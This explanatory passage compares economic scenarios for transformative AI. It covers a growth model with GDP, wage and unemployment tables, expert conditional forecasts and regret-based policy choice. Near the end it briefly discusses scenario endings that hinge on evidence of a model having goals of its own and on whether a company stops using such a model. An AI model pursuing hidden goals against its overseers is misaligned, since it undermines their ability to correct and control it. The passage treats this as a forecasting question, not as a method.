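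The disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates the last question. Both accept that individual technologies follow an S-shaped curve of rapid growth and then saturation. Kurzweil thinks new technologies keep replacing old ones fast enough for overall progress to remain exponential. Modis thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the same data can support both views. Modis predicted that internet use would stabilise at about 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

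Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if they grow together, and accelerates without limit if innovations grow faster. This resembles the threshold in models of AI research, so which world we are in is partly an empirical question. Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the answer as beyond scientific proof, because experiments could narrow the range of plausible answers for AI research over the next few years. Their view is more convincing for claims that cover centuries, because there is only one history to study.

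The strongest transformationalists treat the arrival of superhuman AI as inevitable. They believe the process converges, so wars, laws and company decisions can only change when it arrives. Many of them also think it matters enormously who builds it first. The two beliefs are compatible if the technology converges but control over it is path-dependent.

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable may help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. David made a similar point about keyboards, that a system can win because buyers expect it to. Arthur (1989) argues in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about what later users will choose can also make lock-in worse. Convincing evidence that a race was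 unwinnable or unnecessary could therefore change which future follows, even if chips and algorithms stayed the same.

### How to tell a lasting lead from a fading one

*The race to economic supremacy in the Age of AGI* (Faster, Please!) names three futures for countries after human-level AI: convergence, divergence and runaway dominance. A basic test is to compare each country's or company's lead with its lead a few years earlier. If a lead of 8 points usually shrinks to 4, leads are eroding; if it stays near 8, they are persisting; and if it grows to 16, they are compounding. The comparison should cover unreleased models, revenue and compute as well as public test scores.

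| Claim | Signs of path dependence | Signs of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| A research lead compounds | The same company stays ahead, and its lead grows on private tests | Rivals keep catching up, and the top place changes hands |
| Chips and software lock in methods | Better methods stay unused for several generations of chips | Companies build new chips and tools soon after a better method appears |
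| Early owners and rules persist | Early owners keep their share after losing their technical lead | Newcomers gain share, and governments revise the rules |
| The order of automation matters | Countries that automated in different orders stay different | Those countries become alike once both kinds of automation arrive |

Temporary shocks would be better evidence than trends of whether early events have lasting effects, since a company that stays ahead may simply still have more money or better staff. Suppose an export ban cuts one company's chip supply for a year and then ends. If the company regains its position within two or three years, the ban only delayed it. If it is still far behind a decade later, with the same access to chips, money and staff as its rivals, the ban had a lasting effect.

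## How can the scenarios be compared on one scale?

Governments have to compare possible futures in advance because they can't wait ten years to find out whether an early lead lasted. The comparison is difficult because scenario makers report different things. The AI Futures Project gives the growth of world output over the 2030s, the Government Office for Science scores adoption in 2030 from 1 to 5, and Moll and Imas discuss growth over the next 10 to 15 years.

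The same scenario can yield very different GDP figures, depending on the baseline. In one modelled future, American GDP at the start of 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, 40% higher than in mid-2026 and 49% higher than in 2024, and it is growing by 15% a year. An analyst who compared the 49% with a figure of 32% from someone else's scenario could mistake a difference in baseline for a large disagreement.

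A fair comparison starts every scenario from the same conditions, ends on the same date and uses the same measures of the outcome. It also changes one limit at a time, because if a scenario has more chips, fewer regulations and better robots, we can't tell which of them mattered.

### One model, three futures

Those GDP figures come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model to project growth, wages and unemployment from a few assumptions about AI. The paper models three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme change. All three start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, and the paper doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

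Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published the paper, and the authors used Anthropic's Claude as a research and writing assistant. One important input comes from a study of records of how people use Claude at work, which Peter McCrory, one of the authors, co-wrote. The authors state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Korinek and Jones built some of the earlier growth models that other economists use to discuss AI, so the paper's agreement with those models is not independent evidence.

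The central calculation is short. Let m be the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, d the share of the work on those tasks that people actually do with AI, and a the fall in the cost of that work, in natural logarithms. Labour receives 60% of income at the start, so total factor productivity rises by about

0.6 × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, mostly because AI makes capital more profitable and firms install 14% more of it.

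Two more inputs determine who gains: the share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI takes over. The model divides workers into those in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work, about 62% of employment) and everyone else. AI directly affects only cognitive jobs. Workers who lose these jobs look for other work, which takes time because wages fall slowly and an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

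| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | | |
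| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, against no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, because they receive a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Owners of capital receive 81% more. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, would restore the income of cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

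The model can also put ordinary people's beliefs on the same scale. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all the necessary questions. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario, but results varied widely, with the middle half running from 3% to 10%.

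### Changing one assumption at a time

The three scenarios change every assumption about AI at once, so comparing them can't show which assumption matters most. But the paper includes a formula for an economy where displaced workers find new jobs immediately, which lets us change each assumption separately. The table starts with the substantial scenario and moves one assumption at a time to its extreme value.

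| Assumption moved to its extreme value | GDP in 2030, against no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +8.9% |
| Tasks AI can affect (30% to 50%) | +15.5% |
| Share of that work done with AI (40% to 60%) | +13.8% |
| Productivity gain on that work (57% to 123%) | +11.1% |
| New human tasks (0.25 to 0) | +10.9% |
| AI use that replaces a worker (75% to 90%) | +9.8% |
| All five | +43.3% |

The changes add about 17 percentage points in total when made separately and 34 when made together. No single assumption is the binding constraint here, because loosening each one increases the gain from loosening the others. How much work AI does matters more than how well it does it, because the tasks left to people remain weak links.

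A shortage of capability and a shortage of adoption can have the same effect in the model, because m and d are always multiplied together. AI would do 12% of all work if it could affect 60% of tasks and did 20% of that work, or if it could affect 20% of tasks and did 60% of that work. But a government would want to help firms use AI in the first case, while better AI would have more room to help in the second.

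Korinek and colleagues also varied how much the supply of capital responds to higher returns. They normally assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3%, which in the extreme scenario puts GDP 32% and average wages 10% above the path without AI. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% above that path and average wages 30% above it. If a 1% higher return brought in only 1% more capital, GDP would be 21% above it and average wages 9% below it. Slow investment therefore lowers wages as well as GDP, because AI takes over workers' tasks before the economy has enough new capital to raise the value of the rest of their work.

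The other test assumes that cognitive wages fall immediately to the level at which firms want to employ everyone. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would then drop from 11.9% to 3.1%, but cognitive wages would be 42% below their path without AI. GDP would be 37% above its path without AI. So the supply of capital is the tighter limit on output, while slow wage adjustment accounts for most of the unemployment.

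### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It treats compute like any other capital, so it can't show the effects of a chip shortage. It also leaves out financial crises, political reactions, catastrophic risks and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further job losses. It assumes that displaced workers who move to another kind of job immediately earn as much as everyone else there, which is rarely true.

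AI research has little effect in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because new ideas don't lead to better AI or more automation. A user who expects a software intelligence explosion has to enter its consequences by hand, as a larger productivity gain or a wider range of tasks. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably too low. The model can therefore show what would follow from a takeoff that spread through office work, but not whether a takeoff will happen.

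Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the share of work that AI automates, which is an assumption in the Anthropic Institute's model. GATE's users make assumptions about chips, algorithms and the amount of compute needed to automate the economy's tasks. GATE then calculates how much people invest in AI, how much work AI takes over as a result, and how much of the extra output goes into more compute and other capital.

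In the GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI also does 30% of all work, but growth is about 15%. The definitions of a task differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. GATE also gives more weight to the cycle in which output pays for compute and compute raises output, and it allows full automation if there is enough compute.

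GATE is better suited to studying the effects of a chip shortage, and the Anthropic Institute's model to studying what would happen to office workers. An analyst could enter the share of work automated in GATE into the other model. But both models would need the same assumptions about investment, or the analyst would be treating capital as plentiful in one half of the calculation and scarce in the other.

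### Asking forecasters about each future

Forecasters can also consider factors that no model includes. But a single overall forecast of slow growth might mean that they expect weak AI, or that they expect strong AI to have little effect. Conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if AI reached a stated level, separate these possibilities.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. It described three levels of AI capability in 2030:

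- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions left out adoption, and the researchers reminded participants that laws, customs and practical difficulties could delay it.

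On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their median forecasts for annual growth from 2025 to 2029 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting those rates by the probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. The AI professionals and superforecasters both expected 3.7% under rapid progress. For 2045 to 2049, the economists' forecast under rapid progress rose only to 3.5%, while the AI professionals' rose to 5.3%.

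To compare these forecasts with the Anthropic Institute's results, we have to convert those results into average growth over the same five years. Growth in the extreme scenario is 15% in the final year but averages about 8% over the period. The two groups of researchers also measure labour's share of income differently, so the table gives changes in that share instead of levels.

| | Average growth, 2025–29 | Change in labour's share by 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 |
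|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, slow progress | 2.0% | −0.5 points | 5.0% |
| Model, modest change | 2.3% | −0.6 points | 3.9% |
| Economists, moderate progress | 2.6% | −1.5 points | 5.0% |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.3% | −3.5 points | 6.0% |
| Model, substantial change | 3.7% | −3.9 points | 4.6% |
| Model, extreme change | 7.9% | −14.8 points | 11.9% |

The economists' forecast under rapid progress is close to the model's substantial scenario, in which AI does only 12% of all work. The AI in the economists' rapid scenario would surpass people at most tasks, so they must expect firms to use only a small part of what it can do by 2030, or expect that use to add little to output. Even under rapid progress, the median economist gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5%.

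Anyone can compare their own beliefs with these. The Anthropic Institute has put its model online, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* links to a tool that compares a reader's forecasts with the economists'.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Conditional forecasts can also show why experts disagree. Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, so their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4% because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%, and they disagree about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

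Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 in this way:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

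Disagreement about the effects of AI is therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI itself. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people whose economic forecasts differ mainly disagree about how capable AI will become.

The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one category for this calculation, so it missed disagreement about which of the two to expect. That disagreement was large, since the middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so separating the two categories would move only about 2 of the 16 percentage points if every economist had used those medians.

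A more serious problem is that "rapid progress" has no upper limit. One person may imagine AI slightly better than most workers, while another imagines a superintelligence. Their growth forecasts would then differ because they imagined different AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues accept that this could happen, though they found little sign of it in the written explanations. They also suspect that showing participants charts of past growth may have kept some forecasts too close to historical rates.

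The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The emphasis on past technologies suggests that many see diffusion as the binding constraint, but it doesn't show that they are right. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, yet its economic forecasts were similar.

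### Choosing a plan without agreed odds

A government may have to act before experts agree on the probabilities. It can still compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future.

Suppose a government can fund safeguards for very capable AI, fund faster diffusion of AI to firms and households, or spend nothing while it waits for more evidence. The payoffs below are invented, and the regret is in brackets.

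| Plan | Takeoff | Shared abundance | Slow progress | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 6 (0) | 6 (3) | 4 (3) | 5.3 | 3 |
| Faster diffusion | 1 (5) | 9 (0) | 7 (0) | 5.7 | 5 |
| Waiting | 0 (6) | 4 (5) | 6 (1) | 3.3 | 6 |

The government should choose safeguards if it wants to minimize its largest regret, or faster diffusion if it wants the highest average payoff and considers the three futures equally likely. Waiting is a mistake whatever the probabilities, because faster diffusion does better than waiting in every future.

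The choice between safeguards and diffusion depends only on the probability of a takeoff, p. Safeguards do better by 5 in a takeoff and worse by 3 in each of the other futures. They have the higher average payoff when

5p > 3(1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.375. People who disagree about whether slow progress or shared abundance is more likely can ignore that disagreement, since it doesn't affect the choice. They only need to agree on whether a takeoff is more or less likely than 37.5%.

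This threshold depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. If faster diffusion led to a disaster worth −20 in a takeoff instead of a payoff of 1, safeguards would be better whenever p was above about 10%. The economists' 14% for rapid progress lies between the two thresholds, so people who all used it as p could still choose different plans if they disagreed about the damage. However, 14% isn't the probability of a takeoff, because most of the economists expect only moderate growth even if progress is rapid.

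Minimising the largest regret also has a well-known flaw, which is that adding a plan the government wouldn't choose can change the recommendation. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, a huge bet on abundance, with payoffs of 0, 14 and 0. The best result under shared abundance is now 14, so the largest regret rises to 8 for safeguards and stays at 5 for faster diffusion. The fourth plan's largest regret is 7, so the recommendation changes from safeguards to faster diffusion. The rule is more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for making the final choice.

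### Plans that can change

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND helped develop, puts that search for weaknesses first. Analysts test each plan under very many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. In the invented example, faster diffusion fails only in a takeoff, so the government could start with diffusion and switch to safeguards if it saw signs of a takeoff.

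Suppose this flexible plan has payoffs of 4, 8 and 6. Its average is 6 and its largest regret is 2, so it beats the original plans on both measures. But if the government doesn't notice the takeoff in time, the payoff in a takeoff is only 1, as with ordinary diffusion. The flexible plan's largest regret is smaller than that of safeguards only if the government notices in time in more than two-thirds of takeoffs.

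The International Monetary Fund (IMF) took a similar approach at a December 2025 workshop that Korinek helped organise. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants compared two futures over five years. AI capability advances rapidly in both. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and slow organisations hold back adoption. In "runaway diffusion", automation spreads quickly through services and industry, and job losses come earlier.

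Keeping capability the same in both futures makes it easier to see what adoption contributes. It also covers a case the British scenarios leave out, in which very capable AI spreads slowly. However, regulation, infrastructure and organisations all differ between the two futures, so we can't tell from the exercise which of them holds adoption back. The participants thought organisational and regulatory problems mattered more than infrastructure. The price of using some leading models had fallen by over 99% while adoption remained uneven, so price is probably not the main obstacle for many firms.

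Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that policy advice has to work well across many futures. Their recommendations include stronger tax and welfare systems, better monitoring of financial risks, and more competition. They report that workshop participants identified the state's capacity as a binding constraint on sharing the gains, because governments have to adapt taxes, social protection and regulation quickly. Nobody has tested this judgement by comparing otherwise similar countries with stronger and weaker governments.

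A government with good tax records and a working payment system could help displaced workers in either future. Setting these systems up in advance would cost money even if few people lost their jobs, but much less than building them during a crisis.

### Which observations tell the futures apart?

A flexible plan needs indicators that are much more likely to appear in one future than in the others. Suppose a government gives a takeoff a 20% chance, and AI then sets a new record on a difficult test. If the chance of such a record was 95% before a takeoff and 90% otherwise, the probability of a takeoff rises only to 21%. If the government instead sees something that had a 60% chance of appearing before a takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise, the probability rises to 60%, which is above the 37.5% threshold and would change the plan.

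In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI 2027 places its crucial decision in autumn 2027, about 30 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the decision would come after about 46 months, in early 2029.

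This is a useful check on how fast the story is unfolding, although the group assessed its own work. It provides no evidence about which ending is more likely, because better test scores, rising revenue, a close Chinese competitor and models that misbehave fit both. The endings diverge only when people decide how to respond to evidence that a model has goals of its own. It would be more informative to see whether a company stops using such a model for its research, lets outsiders inspect it, and goes back to designs whose reasoning people can read.

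OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence for the slowdown ending in AI 2027. OpenAI gave up a product launch, whereas the committee in the scenario faces a harder choice, because it has to give up research speed while a competitor is catching up.

Most of the differences between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios also appear after 2027, but the share of work done with AI separates them earlier than most economic statistics do. In the model, that share was about 1.4% in mid-2026. By the start of 2028 it reaches about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. The number of firms using AI is less informative, because a firm that uses it for a few emails counts as much as one that has reorganised its whole business.

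| Observation | What it helps to tell apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes longer tasks | Slow progress from continued rapid progress in capability | Whether firms use it and who gains |
| More firms report using AI | Very little: it happens in nearly every scenario | How much work AI does |
| AI does 7% of all work by early 2028 | Extreme from modest change | Whether robots follow, and whether research speeds up |
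| Real interest rates rise sharply | Investors who expect a transformation from those who don't | Whether they expect rapid growth or a catastrophe |
| A company stops using a suspect model for research | The two endings of AI 2027 | Whether competitors do the same |

Interest rates are an unusual indicator because they can move before AI changes the economy. If people expect to be much richer soon, or fear that they won't live to use their savings, they save less, which pushes rates up. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in current rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

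Labour's share of income can also fall under either rapid or modest growth. In the extreme scenario growth is rapid, and compensating cognitive workers would take a little more than a third of the extra output. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI replaces many workers, creates no new tasks for people and raises productivity only moderately, while investors are slow to supply capital. GDP is then 7% higher than without AI, but compensating the cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. A government that saw labour's share fall while growth stayed modest would have far less to share out, and would need to know that before promising a dividend.
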